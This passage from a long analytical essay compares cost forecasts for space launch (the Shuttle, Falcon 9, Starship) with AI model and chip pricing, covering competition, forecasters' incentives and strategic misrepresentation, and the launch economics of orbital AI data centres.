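Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, reported a gross margin of 75 percent for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. A chip that cost it $1 to make therefore sold for about $4. If competition reduced that margin to 50 percent, the price would halve without any technical progress. Nvidia could also find cheaper ways to make its chips and keep its prices the same. The 30 percent annual fall in hardware costs that Gundlach and colleagues used reflects the prices buyers pay, which include Nvidia's margin, so it doesn't measure how quickly chips get cheaper to make.

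Shortages can make even existing chips more expensive. In January 2026 Amazon raised its price for reserving some of Nvidia's H200 chips by about 15 percent, although it had been renting out that model for more than a year. Memory chips had also become much more expensive since late 2025, because data centres were competing for them with makers of phones and computers, but that didn't change what Amazon had paid for its H200s. As with Neutron, customers were paying to secure limited capacity.

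Large buyers have reacted much as satellite companies did. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, is planning a chip factory called Terafab with Tesla, and Intel has joined the project. SpaceX says the factory could ease future chip shortages and might lower the cost of compute. Like a new rocket, a chip factory takes years to build, so it won't help buyers who need chips now.

Companies that sell access to models face more competition than launch companies or Nvidia do, since many firms can host the same downloadable model. But the extra fall in prices that Gundlach and colleagues attributed to competition can't last, because a markup can shrink only so far. If competition lowered prices 2.5-fold a year, the rate they found for mathematics, a company charging six times its costs would be selling at cost within two years. A forecaster who extends the past fall in prices is partly assuming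 that markups will keep shrinking.

Markups can also grow, as DeepSeek's did. It apparently sold at close to cost in early 2025, but by 2026 it was charging developers nearly six times its direct costs, judging by its 82.9 percent gross margin. The higher prices it introduced for busy hours that August suggest that capacity was scarce. It could also raise prices because its rivals' leading models still cost several times more. SpaceX was in the same position when its main rival was ULA.

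Other prices may be too low to last. SpaceX's AI segment, which includes xAI and the social network X, had revenue of $3,201 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $6,355 million. Even without research and development, which accounted for $5,064 million of its costs, it spent about $1.40 for every dollar of revenue. Customers therefore aren't paying the full cost of the business. This doesn't prove that xAI sells answers below cost, because the segment also includes X's advertising business and data centres that SpaceX is still expanding. SpaceX expects several years of investment before the segment makes sustained profits, even by a measure that leaves out the depreciation of its chips. Until then, investors and Starlink's profits have to cover the losses.

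### When savings reach buyers

Buyers get most of a cost saving when at least two sellers have similar costs and spare capacity, and buyers can easily switch between them. If any of these conditions is missing, prices can stay high while costs fall.

The American launch market in late 2026 falls short on all three. No rival has yet matched Falcon 9's costs over a long record of flights, new customers face waits of years, and moving a valuable satellite to an unfamiliar rocket is risky. Cargo flights to the space station, where Kim found prices falling, come closer because NASA buys them regularly and the payloads are standard. A forecast that Starship will be cheap to fly is therefore little help in predicting what customers will pay, at least until another company can offer something comparable.

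In AI, the first and third conditions mostly hold for models somewhat behind the frontier. Several companies offer similar performance, and many customers can switch by changing a few lines of software, so savings from better algorithms should reach them fairly quickly. Customers are less certain to benefit from cheaper chip production, because Nvidia has fewer serious competitors and chips are scarce. At the frontier, a developer with a clear lead can charge extra until others catch up. That has usually taken months, whereas launch customers have been waiting more than ten years for a rival to match Falcon 9.

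## Did the forecasters gain from the numbers they gave?

Companies and agencies that build rockets or AI models also supply many of the forecasts that governments, customers and investors rely on, and they often gain if people believe a particular number. NASA needed the White House to think that the Shuttle would be cheap, and an AI company raising money needs investors to think that the next model will be expensive but worth the money. These incentives are a reason for suspicion, but they don't show that anyone lied, since people who spend years on a project tend to believe in it.

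### Telling optimism from deception

Martin Wachs, an American scholar of transport planning, asked people who had forecast costs and passenger numbers for new urban railways how they had done it. *Ethics and Advocacy in Forecasting for Public Policy* (1990) describes planners whose superiors had sent their forecasts back, sometimes repeatedly, until the numbers looked good enough to win federal money. This is strategic misrepresentation, which means deliberately understating costs or overstating benefits to win approval or money. It differs from honest optimism because the forecaster doesn't believe the published number.

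Forecasters rarely admit to giving false numbers, so Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl looked for evidence in the errors. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), they compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Almost nine in ten cost more than estimated, and across the whole sample actual costs averaged 28 percent above the estimates. Honest technical mistakes should produce overestimates as well as underestimates and should shrink as methods improve, but these errors were mostly underestimates and had not shrunk in 70 years. The researchers concluded that lying best explained the pattern.

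Sincere optimism also produces one-sided errors, which makes such errors weaker evidence that forecasters lied. Choosing between projects can produce them too, as Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau showed in *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls* (2013). Suppose five projects would each cost $100 million, and honest estimates scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of $20 million. If the government builds the project with the lowest estimate, that estimate will average about $77 million, and the project will cost about 30 percent more than estimated.

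Comparing forecasters with different incentives helps more. In a 2005 study of traffic forecasts, Flyvbjerg and his colleagues found that planners overestimated passengers on new railways by an average of 106 percent. Railway planners usually need high passenger numbers to justify a subsidy. Road forecasts were often badly wrong too, but in both directions, and actual traffic was slightly higher than forecast on average.

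The best evidence is a private figure that differs from the public one, preferably in a document from the time. Forecasters' spending can also show what they believe. An agency that expects 50 flights a year should be building enough fuel tanks for 50.

### Finding enough flights

NASA needed White House approval to start the Shuttle, and at the budget office's 10 percent discount rate, only a Shuttle that flew very often could justify its cost. Heppenheimer's history, republished by the National Space Society, describes how NASA officials looked for savings. In February 1970, NASA official Dale Wyatt assumed that the country would have a space station needing supplies every two weeks, although nobody had agreed to build one. On that assumption, resupply would cost $1.625 billion a year with expendable rockets and $480 million with the Shuttle, a saving of over $1 billion a year.

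Robert Lindley, who ran NASA's first economic study of the Shuttle, gathered estimates of possible savings from colleagues at headquarters. Joseph McGolrick, a NASA manager, recalled in 1984 that Lindley charmed people into giving numbers even though they objected that the information didn't exist. McGolrick thought that after four or five rounds the group had a justification "without any real basis at all." Wachs heard similar accounts from railway planners.

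NASA also needed the military, because its own most ambitious programme supplied only 25 flights a year in the budget office's comparison of August 1969. The only scenario that came near a 10 percent return assumed 55 flights a year, including 30 from the Defense Department, twice the actual military launch rate. The budget office had created that scenario itself, so it had shown NASA which assumption would provide the proof it was demanding.

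Military traffic also affected the design. In January 1971 NASA agreed with the Air Force on a payload of 65,000 pounds and a cargo bay 60 feet long. The budget office later proposed a cheaper orbiter with a bay half as long and less than half the payload, which could still carry about 80 percent of the planned cargoes. NASA refused. George Shultz, the budget director, eventually took NASA's side because the Shuttle was to serve the entire nation. Thompson, the programme manager, denied that the Air Force had forced anything on NASA and said his engineers wanted the orbiter's delta wings for safety. Even if he was right about the wings, that doesn't explain why anyone expected military launches to double.

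The number of planned flights kept rising after the Shuttle was approved. NASA had planned for 440 flights before it settled on 581, and in 1973 it told GAO to expect 779. About a third of the 779 were "sorties", in which the Shuttle would carry experiments up and bring them home on the same trip. The earlier plan had no sorties, and without them the total would have fallen to about 520. Expendable rockets could not fly sorties, so the cost comparison included a space station in the cost of using them.

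### What NASA's managers believed

In 2003 Thompson told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that "anyone reasonably knew" the Shuttle wouldn't fly 50 times a year, and that his team had never expected more than 10 or 12 flights a year (transcript in *Report Volume VI*, 2003). He also said the very low costs per flight "were never real". They covered only the costs that differed between designs and left out things any Shuttle would need, such as a control centre.

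This is the kind of private figure that would indicate misrepresentation, and it is about a quarter of the public one. But Thompson was speaking three decades later, when he knew the outcome and was defending the vehicle he had built. He also blamed Mathematica for adding flights, although the counts came from the wish lists of NASA and the other customers. His evidence about the factory at Michoud, Louisiana, which made the disposable tanks, is more convincing. He said NASA had left room there to expand to at most 24 tanks a year. Each flight used one tank, yet The Space Review found that NASA was still predicting 40 to 50 flights a year in 1980. NASA could perhaps have enlarged the factory again, but it was publicly forecasting about twice as many flights as it had prepared to supply.

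There is evidence of honest optimism too. In May 1969 Francis Clauser, who chaired engineering at the California Institute of Technology and wasn't asking the White House for a budget, predicted that an average citizen could afford a trip to the Moon within a decade. In October 1971 a panel under Alexander Flax, reviewing the Shuttle for the president's science adviser, used 40 flights a year in its own calculations. It estimated that the Shuttle would then save $280 million a year on launches, or $60 million if a flight cost twice NASA's estimate. One of the panel's staff later said that NASA's people must have been "on hemp" when they talked about 60 flights a year. The panel was sceptical of the Shuttle and may have accepted 40 only for the sake of argument.

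The buyer seems to have removed the safety margin from the development cost forecast. Thompson recalled that NASA asked for $5.15 billion, plus $1 billion for contingencies and 18 extra months in case of trouble. The budget office approved only the $5.15 billion and the earlier launch date, because it never budgeted for contingencies. When Thompson complained, NASA's comptroller told him to be quiet, since he had got his programme.

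This evidence suggests that at least some managers probably exaggerated the flight rate deliberately. It is much less likely that they deliberately understated the cost of building the Shuttle. The flight rate mattered more to approval than any other assumption, and it was the last one anybody could check.

The inflated savings estimates probably misled Congress and the public more than the White House, because Nixon's advisers approved the Shuttle mostly for reasons other than savings. Heppenheimer reports that in November 1971 two budget officials wrote that the Shuttle was "not an economic system under optimistic assumptions" and that prestige and technology were the real considerations. Days later the budget office told Nixon that NASA's investment figures were too low, perhaps by 50 percent. That office's job was to cut spending, and its warning was too pessimistic, since development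 overran by only 17 percent.

### Mathematica and Heiss's defence

The budget office had recommended Mathematica, which worked for NASA under a $400,000 contract. The contract appeared to create a conflict of interest, but Heiss and Morgenstern argued against the design that NASA's managers wanted. In late 1971 they sent their report directly to NASA's administrator so that nobody could suppress it. Charles Donlan, the acting head of the Shuttle programme, said that Morgenstern was "nobody's kept child" and that NASA couldn't control what he did.

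NASA controlled what Mathematica had to work with. It supplied the lists of missions through another contractor, and for the first report it refused to let the firm study partly reusable designs. Mathematica tested programmes of 500 to 900 flights and found that the Shuttle would break even at 506, so nearly every case it tried was bound to favour the Shuttle. An honest analyst can produce a misleading answer if the client chooses the range of cases.

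*The Space Shuttle Decision Revisited*, a blog post, quotes a later defence of the analysis, apparently by Heiss, that calls the $5 million launch a "fairy tale". According to the defence, every report and all testimony to Congress gave a range of $15 million to $30 million a flight, in 1970 dollars, for the type of Shuttle NASA chose. The cost depended on launch rates of up to 24 a year, and the reports stated a 2 percent risk of failure.

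The documents from the time of the decision mostly contradict this. The figure behind the approval was $10.45 million a flight, and Heiss and Morgenstern tested rates of 38 flights a year and above, not 24 and below. In their report to the administrator a few months earlier, they had written that a launch could cost "as low as $6 million or even less". NASA told GAO in 1973 that it expected to lose no more than one orbiter in the first 1,000 flights. The budget office did give Nixon a range that reached $30 million, but that was the cost of launching a small glider on a throwaway rocket, so the range reflected a choice between vehicles rather than the uncertainty about any one of them.

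Heiss deserves some credit, since he and Morgenstern published a margin of error for the investment and tried several discount rates. Reviews after the decision may also have printed the wider range. According to Pielke (2011), the average flight from 1991 to 2010 cost about $1 billion, or roughly $220 million in early-1970s dollars, which is seven times the top of even that range.

### Who gains from which AI forecast?

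In AI, whether a speaker gains from a high or a low cost figure depends on what they are selling. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has made claims both as a seller of models and as an incumbent facing newcomers. Amodei was raising money for Anthropic when he forecast very high training costs. DeepSeek was little known when it reported a very low training cost.

| Claim | What the speaker's company could gain | Later evidence |
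|---|---|---|
| Altman, February 2025: a given level of AI gets ten times cheaper every year | Customers who build products before the models are affordable | 5- to 13-fold a year |
| Amodei, August 2023: models costing over $1 billion in 2024 and perhaps $10 billion in 2025 | Investors willing to supply such sums | $490 million for the largest known final run of 2025 |
| DeepSeek, December 2024: V3's training run cost $5.6 million | Attention, customers and recruits | Plausible for one run, with earlier research left out |
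| Altman, June 2023: competing with OpenAI on $10 million is hopeless | Fewer funded rivals | V3's run cost less than $10 million, the research behind it probably more |

Altman's tenfold figure comes from his essay *Three Observations*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which also profits from enthusiasm about AI, had published the same rate three months earlier. As evidence, Altman wrote that the price per token had fallen about 150-fold from GPT-4 in early 2023 to GPT-4o in mid-2024. But OpenAI's own price lists show only a four- to sixfold fall. GPT-4 launched at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, and GPT-4o launched at $5 and $15. The 150-fold figure fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that cost $0.15 and $0.60.

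Altman's general claim held up much better than his example. He was describing the cost of a fixed level of performance, and tenfold a year is within the range that two later studies measured for it, one by Roodman and Bye and the other by Gundlach and colleagues. Zhu's index, which falls much more slowly, measures something different. The two studies cover many months before February 2025, so they test his description of the past as well as his forecast.

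A promise of falling prices encourages customers to build products now, but it could frighten investors, who might expect revenue to fall too. Altman answered that concern by adding that lower prices lead to much more use, and he concluded that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop. The essay served OpenAI's interests with both customers and investors. It could still be right, and usage has grown enormously.

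Amodei's public cost estimate can be compared with one that was close to private. In April 2023 TechCrunch obtained a pitch deck in which Anthropic told investors that its next frontier model would require $1 billion of spending over 18 months. Four months later Amodei gave a similar sum in public. The match is only weak evidence that he believed the figure, because investors were the people he most needed to persuade. An internal budget would be better evidence. Anthropic also predicted in the deck that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Anthropic stood to gain if investors believed this, but Chinese developers were only about eight months behind in 2026.

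Forecasts of spending can be self-fulfilling, unlike forecasts of the Shuttle's flight rate. If investors believe that the next model will cost $10 billion, they may provide the money, and the company will spend it. Congress could pay for orbiters, but its belief in 50 flights a year didn't create the satellites to fill those flights.

The claims about newcomers are harder to score because neither side specified enough. DeepSeek did say what its figure left out, and mostly other people treated the cost of one training run as the cost of a whole company. At an event in Delhi, Altman was asked whether a few engineers with $10 million could build something substantial. He called it "totally hopeless" and then told them to try anyway. DeepSeek had far more people and chips than that, so he was right about the team in the question. But anyone who took his answer to mean that only the richest companies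 could approach the frontier would have been badly surprised by DeepSeek 18 months later.

### Interested people often know more

Ignoring every forecaster with a stake would be a mistake. Altman could see OpenAI's costs and its coming models, and his figure fell within the range that independent researchers later measured. The superforecasters had nothing to sell, and their forecasts were too low on nearly everything. NASA's estimators had no obvious reason to exaggerate the cost of Falcon 9, yet even their commercial estimate was 4.3 times what SpaceX had spent, while SpaceX's own figure held up when NASA checked it.

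Altman's success is only one case, and people remember the bold claims that came true. Still, the launch record suggests where inside knowledge helps. SpaceX reported its past spending reliably, but its forecasts of prices and dates were unreliable. NASA forecast the Shuttle's hardware costs much better than its number of flights. Insiders know their own hardware, but they have no special knowledge of demand, which is often the number they most need to be large. An AI company's estimate of what its current model costs to run therefore deserves more trust than its forecast of how many people will pay for the next one.

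### Correcting for the speaker

A forecaster's errors on similar past predictions can be used to correct a new one. For example, SpaceX's 2018 launch price was 1.15 times the figure Musk gave in 2011, 4.1 times the $15 million SpaceX was promising in 2013, and at least 2.7 times the target per kilogram reported in 2014. The geometric mean of these three ratios is about 2.3. If SpaceX promised a $10 million launch (an invented figure), a reasonable first guess would be $23 million, with a range of $11 million to $41 million to cover the past errors.

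Three ratios are very few, and they aren't independent because they all use the same 2018 price list. It might be wise to apply only part of the correction and to rely more on the record of other companies. The correction also has to match the quantity it is applied to. SpaceX tends to take three times as long as promised to finish new vehicles, but that is no reason to raise a cost figure that an auditor has already verified.

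Governments have tried this on a larger scale. In 2004 Britain's transport department adopted adjustments based on Flyvbjerg's data. Planners had to add 40 percent to the estimated cost of a railway to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 57 percent to have an 80 percent chance. But planners who expect the adjustment can lower their estimates beforehand, so a correction works best when the forecaster doesn't know about it or can't easily respond to it.

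When a forecaster has no track record, statements that hurt the speaker deserve extra weight. A ULA executive lost his job for admitting why the company wouldn't bid against SpaceX, and his remarks were probably more informative than ULA's official doubts about reuse. Financial commitments are useful for a similar reason. A company that signs a long contract for chips, or an agency that builds a factory to make tanks for 24 flights a year, has committed money based on a forecast, which may differ from the one it gives in public.

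## What launch prices do plans for data centres in orbit assume?

Several companies want to run AI chips on solar-powered satellites, which would make launch prices part of the cost of an AI answer. Their plans depend on launches much cheaper than any on sale today. Google bases its case on a price of $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, about a seventeenth of Falcon 9's current list price, and SpaceX is counting on an even lower price.

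### Who plans to do this

The satellites would circle the Earth from pole to pole along the line between day and night, so their panels would almost always be in sunlight. In a Google paper, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) estimate that a panel in this orbit would receive up to eight times as much energy in a year as one on the ground at middle latitudes. Getting power from space down to Earth has always been a major obstacle to using it, but chips in orbit would use the power where it is collected and send down only their results.

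Google calls its research effort Project Suncatcher. The paper outlines a group of 81 satellites within a kilometre of a central point, exchanging data by laser. They have to fly close together because a laser beam spreads with distance, which weakens the signal so that it carries less data. On 1 October 2026 Google launched a prototype built with the satellite company Planet. It carried four of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and shared a Falcon 9 with other small satellites, according to *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026). By the end of the month the prototype had returned its first AI response (Beals, 2026, *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*).

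SpaceX is designing a network called Starmind with Nvidia. On 6 November, Elon Musk guessed that its launches would begin in the third quarter of 2027 and reach "very, very large volume" in 2029 (Rogers 2026, *Elon Musk touts data centers in space at Baron Investment Conference*). New SpaceX vehicles have typically taken about three times as long as promised. If Starmind takes that much longer too, its first launch will come between late 2028 and the summer of 2029.

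### Comparing a launch with an electricity bill

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compared the price of launching a satellite with the price of electricity for a data centre on the ground. To put both in the same units, they spread the launch price over the satellite's power output and working life:

launch price per kW per year = (price per kg × kg per kW) ÷ years of service

Their best case is SpaceX's Starlink v2 mini, which weighs 575 kg and should last five years. SpaceX hasn't published its power output, so they estimated 28 kW from the size of its panels. That is 20.5 kg per kilowatt, so at $200 per kilogram the launch costs about $820 per kilowatt per year ($810 with their unrounded figures). American data centres pay $570 to $3,000 for the same power, depending mostly on local electricity prices.

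The answer depends on the satellite's weight as much as on the launch price. A Starlink satellite doesn't carry racks of AI chips or the equipment to cool them, so 20.5 kg per kilowatt may be too low. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a more sceptical study, uses about 40 kg. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) uses only 10 kg, based on a claim by Musk.

| Launch price per kg | At 10 kg per kW | At 20.5 kg per kW | At 40 kg per kW |
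|---|---|---|---|
| $3,360 (Falcon 9 list price, 2026) | $6,700 | $13,800 | $26,900 |
| $1,000 | $2,000 | $4,100 | $8,000 |
| $200 | $400 | $820 | $1,600 |
| $100 | $200 | $410 | $800 |

At Starlink's weight per kilowatt, launch has to cost less than about $730 per kilogram to match the most expensive ground power, and less than $140 to match the cheapest. A price of $1,000 would be far below today's but still too high. At Musk's figure of 10 kg per kilowatt, $1,000 would be low enough to match ground power in places where electricity is expensive.

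### How much is cheap power worth?

The comparison leaves out the chips, which cost money in either place, and the satellite, which replaces a building on the ground. *Orbital Data Centers* instead starts from the cost of building a ground data centre and calculates how much that allows for an orbital one. If the spacecraft weighs 40 kg per kilowatt, a ground cost of $10,000 per kilowatt allows $250 per kilogram for building and launching it, and a ground cost of $40,000 allows $1,000. Launch at $200 per kilogram would leave between $50 and $800 per kilogram for building the satellite. Every extra $1,000 per kilowatt spent on operations or on links to the ground reduces that by $25 per kilogram.

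Electricity is also a small part of what AI costs. By Epoch AI's figures, a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $8,500 per kilowatt per year, and running costs are only about 11 percent of that. Launching the same capacity would add $13,800 per kilowatt per year at Falcon 9's list price, or $820 at Google's target of $200 per kilogram, which is about as much as moving to orbit could save. Meeting that target would therefore make orbit roughly competitive on power, but it wouldn't make AI much cheaper.

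Musk has a different argument, that there won't be enough power on the ground. He told the conference that adding even 200 gigawatts of AI capacity a year would require going into space. If he is right, a company might pay well over $200 per kilogram, because chips without electricity earn nothing. But the case for orbit then depends on forecasts of both AI demand and launch prices.

### Where the $200 comes from

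Agüera y Arcas and colleagues derived their launch price in two ways. They began with Wright's law, using the total mass SpaceX had launched as the measure of output. From Falcon 1 to Falcon Heavy, the price per kilogram fell by about 20 percent with each doubling of that mass. Falcon Heavy started at about $1,800 per kilogram, when SpaceX had launched roughly 400 tonnes in all. Getting from there to $200 takes almost ten doublings:

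1,800 × 0.8^9.85 ≈ 200

400 tonnes × 2^9.85 ≈ 370,000 tonnes

If each Starship carries 200 tonnes, that is about 1,800 flights, or 180 a year for ten years. With 72 percent less mass, the price would still reach $300. (A Cambridge study reported by Young (2026), in *$300 a kilo*, has launch reaching that price by 2040.)

The Google researchers acknowledge that the required number of flights depends heavily on the inputs. They found learning rates between 18 and 24 percent, depending on the data they used. Starship would need to fly about 50 times a year at a learning rate of 24 percent and about 430 times a year at 18 percent.

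The starting point matters even more. SpaceX launched 2,213 tonnes in 2025 alone, so its total must now be at least 2,600 tonnes. At that total, the curve predicts a price below $1,000 per kilogram, but Falcon 9's list price has risen to $3,360. If prices fell from there at a 20 percent learning rate, SpaceX's total would have to reach nearly 17 million tonnes before the price fell to $200, about 45 times Google's figure.

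SpaceX's costs may have followed the curve even though its prices haven't. Outside estimates of Falcon 9's marginal cost are about $700 to $1,300 per kilogram at full capacity. The difference matters to Google, which has to pay SpaceX's price.

The other method was an engineering estimate of SpaceX's own cost for a future version of Starship. It gave about $460 per kilogram if SpaceX threw the whole rocket away, at most $60 if it used each part ten times, and at most $15 if it used each part a hundred times. Fuel alone would cost about $8 per kilogram. With ten uses and a 75 percent margin, SpaceX would charge just under $250 per kilogram.

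On those figures, launching the same Starlink-sized satellite would cost SpaceX about $250 per kilowatt per year and Google about $1,000. Galinger (2026) notes in *Starship’s real test may begin after launch* that a satellite company that depends on SpaceX may be depending on a competitor. Google is in that position with Starmind.

The engineering estimate assumes refurbishment costs about 1 percent as much as the vehicle, based on Falcon 9. But SpaceX reuses only Falcon 9's booster and nose cone, which never reach orbital speed, whereas Starship's upper stage has to survive a return from orbit. The X-15, which had encouraged the Shuttle's designers, never reached orbital speed either. Raising refurbishment to 15 percent increased the estimate for a hundred uses only to $38. The inputs that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe don't include launch pads, permanent staff or development, which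 accounted for most of the Shuttle's cost.

### What Musk has promised

Musk's forecasts for Starship go back several years, and the ones with deadlines have done badly.

| Date | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Orbit within six months | Took seven years |
| November 2019 | About $2 million per flight | No routine flights yet |
| February 2022 | Under $10 million per flight within two or three years | Missed, since Starship first reached orbit four and a half years later |
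| August 2026 | 10 million tonnes to orbit a year | About 4,500 times SpaceX's 2025 total |
| November 2026 | Under $100 per kg | Open |

The August target comes from Dexter (2026), in *Илон Маск назвал цель Starship*. That month, iXBT's *Космический апгрейд века* (2026) reported that the current version of Starship would cost less to launch than Falcon 1 while carrying 200 times the cargo. Google's researchers put Falcon 1 at $30,000 per kilogram or more, so Starship would cost roughly $150 per kilogram.

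Musk gave the November figure at the conference where he discussed Starmind, according to Life.ru's *Маск назвал стоимость доставки груза на орбиту в будущем* (2026). For a rocket carrying 100 tonnes, $100 per kilogram is $10 million per flight, the same as his 2022 forecast. He also said that Starship would cut the cost of reaching space by a factor of 100 or more, but didn't say compared with what. A hundredfold cut would mean $34 per kilogram if he meant Falcon 9's list price, or $545 if he meant the Shuttle's average cost.

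SpaceX's later prices have been about 2.3 times what it promised, with a range of 1.15 to 4.1. Applying those ratios to $100 per kilogram gives a first guess of $230 and a range of roughly $115 to $410. The middle of that range is close to Google's figure. But the record comes from Falcon 9, which SpaceX never made fully reusable, and it does not indicate when Starship will reach such a price.

### What Starship has done

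Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on its fourteenth flight, and released 26 Starlink satellites. *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* (Foust, 2026) reports that one of the upper stage's six engines shut down during the climb, and that SpaceX announced it would not attempt orbit but then changed its mind. The booster also lost an engine but came down in the sea as planned.

The next flight took off on 13 November and released another 26 satellites. After 22.5 hours in space, the upper stage returned to Texas, where mechanical arms on the launch tower caught it. SpaceX had caught three boosters this way on earlier flights, but never an upper stage (Boyle, 2026, *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*). This time SpaceX diverted the booster into the sea after a fuel-system alarm.

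SpaceX has not yet reused a Starship upper stage. It has caught one, Ship 42, but the next flight will use Ship 43, according to 林 (2026) in *SpaceX年底發射排程滿檔 星艦第16次試飛預計12月中旬登場*. SpaceX is aiming to launch on 16 December at the earliest. That would be 33 days after the previous launch, the shortest gap so far, according to Lausson (2026) in *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours*.

Catching the stage removed one serious doubt about full reuse. The cost forecasts now depend on how soon the stage can fly again, because one that needs months of repairs would save much less than one that is ready in days. Musk said in November that SpaceX still had to develop a heat shield that could survive re-entry without lengthy repairs.

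### Which Shuttle assumptions have come back?

The most familiar assumption is the flight rate. NASA promised 48 Shuttle flights a year and never flew more than nine. Google's curve requires an average of 180 Starship flights a year, while one flight every 33 days would be 11 a year. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that 180 is far below SpaceX's own targets, but those targets are too extreme for the comparison to offer much reassurance. At 100 tonnes per flight, launching 10 million tonnes a year would take 100,000 flights, or about 11 an hour.

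A low flight rate would raise Starship's average cost, as it did the Shuttle's. If Starship had fixed costs of $3 billion a year, about what SpaceX spent on developing it in 2025, they would add $83 per kilogram at 180 flights a year carrying 200 tonnes each, and nearly $1,400 per kilogram at 11 flights. Fuel and hardware would be extra.

Musk also expects a much quicker turnaround than the Shuttle's designers did. They hoped to prepare an orbiter in two weeks, and he expects to launch the same booster about once an hour. SpaceX has better evidence for reuse than NASA had, since one Falcon 9 booster had flown 34 times by the end of March 2026, according to Brown. But those flights were spread over several years, and the booster does not reach orbit, so it avoids the return from orbit that a reusable orbiter has to make.

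The forecasts also assume full payloads. Google's calculation uses 200 tonnes, the payload of a future version of Starship, whereas SpaceX designed the vehicle to carry more than 100 tonnes. A half-empty rocket costs nearly as much to fly as a full one, so the cost per kilogram roughly doubles. In NASA's 1972 plan, the average Shuttle load was 12 percent of capacity.

The two programmes differ most in demand. NASA relied on other organisations to build satellites for the Shuttle, but SpaceX can fill Starship with its own, as it already does on most Falcon 9 launches. So it can raise the flight rate without waiting for launch customers, as long as Starlink's subscribers keep paying for the network.

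Starlink alone probably isn't enough to reach $200. Ten years at SpaceX's 2025 rate would put about 22,000 tonnes into orbit, 6 percent of the 370,000 that Google's curve requires. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think launches are unlikely to grow enough without large satellite networks from other companies, and they suggest orbital AI as one source of demand. This is circular, as the Shuttle's economics were, because orbital AI needs cheap launches and cheap launches need something like orbital AI. Musk's target of 10 million tonnes has a similar basis. At 10 kg per kilowatt, it is exactly the weight of a terawatt of orbital computing, the amount he has talked about adding each year.

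For the price to fall along Google's curve, someone would have to buy launches while they were still expensive. Launching the full 370,000 tonnes would cost about $110 billion, an average of $290 per kilogram. That is a lot for the launch industry, but OpenAI alone planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. AI companies could afford the early launches if they were confident that data centres in orbit would work. NASA's potential customers for the Shuttle had far less money, and many of them didn't want what it offered.

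### Heat, radiation and broken chips

Cooling is harder in orbit because there is no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. *Google's strangest data center experiment is finally leaving Earth* (Udinmwen, 2026) suggests that heat could be Suncatcher's biggest obstacle. A surface at 27 °C radiates about 410 watts per square metre from each side, so a megawatt of chips would need some 1,200 square metres of two-sided radiator, even ignoring heat from the Sun and the Earth. Powering the chips would also take about 3,700 square metres of solar panels, at the output Google assumes for Starlink's panels.

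These areas are large but not impossible, and there are ways to reduce them. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so a radiator at 57 °C can be about a third smaller than one at 27 °C. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes putting solar cells, chips and radiators in the same panels to save weight. The objection about cooling is therefore largely about weight. If cooling pushes a satellite from 20 to 40 kg per kilowatt, the launch price per kilogram has to halve to compensate.

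Radiation looks less serious, at least for inference. Google tested one of its TPUs in a proton beam. It expected a shielded chip in orbit to receive about 750 rad over five years. The chip's memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, and everything else worked up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose tested.

Radiation also causes temporary errors. Google's test implies that each chip would make about nine silent errors a year, meaning calculations that go wrong without warning. If the chip produces one answer a second, that is roughly one error in three million answers, which customers might never notice. A training run on 10,000 chips would have one about every six minutes, and each could spread through the rest of the calculation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the effect on training needs more study. Musk said in November that Google's prototype and an earlier satellite with an Nvidia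 chip were working fine, but a few weeks in orbit can't show how well chips will work over five years.

Broken chips may be the most expensive problem. Technicians replace them cheaply on the ground, but nobody can do that in orbit. Google's simplest answer is to launch spares. If 5 percent of the working chips failed each year (an invented rate), the satellite would lose about 12 percent of its planned computing over five years, which would raise the cost of the rest by about 13 percent. That would cancel out the saving from free electricity, even if the launch cost nothing.

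Making satellites last longer would help less than the formula suggests. Ten years of service instead of five would halve the yearly launch price, but chips go out of date. If hardware of a given performance keeps getting 30 percent cheaper each year, a new chip will do the same work for about a sixth of the original price after five years. A ground data centre's owner can install new chips and keep the building and its power supply. In orbit, the solar panels and radiators stay attached to the old chips, so replacing the chips means paying for another launch.

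## Would extrapolating past trends have beaten the experts?

For the Space Shuttle, extrapolation was far more accurate than NASA's original promise, which was too low by a factor of 15. In 1992, Pielke and Byerly used eight years of spending and flights to project a cost of $800 million a flight. The actual cost was about $1 billion.

They were partly lucky, because they overestimated both flights and spending, and the two errors offset each other. If they had got the spending right but still expected eight flights a year, when the actual rate was 4.7, they would have predicted $590 million a flight and been off by a factor of 1.7 instead of 1.3. But they had also published an uncertainty range, and Pielke found that the outcome fell in the middle of it.

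An even simpler method is to assume that past averages will continue. Pielke's yearly table shows that NASA averaged 4.1 flights and $6.6 billion a year from 1983 to 1990, or $1.6 billion a flight. Projecting these averages forward gets the flight rate nearly right, so no error there offsets the overestimate of spending, and the cost per flight is too high by a factor of 1.6. Both methods did far better than assuming a flight rate that NASA had never achieved. Hanushek's 1985 testimony to the Senate used 24 flights for 1989, and NASA flew five.

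This was an easy case because the vehicle, the agency and most of the fixed costs stayed the same for 20 years. Predicting how fast a technology will get cheaper is harder.

### Tests on dozens of technologies

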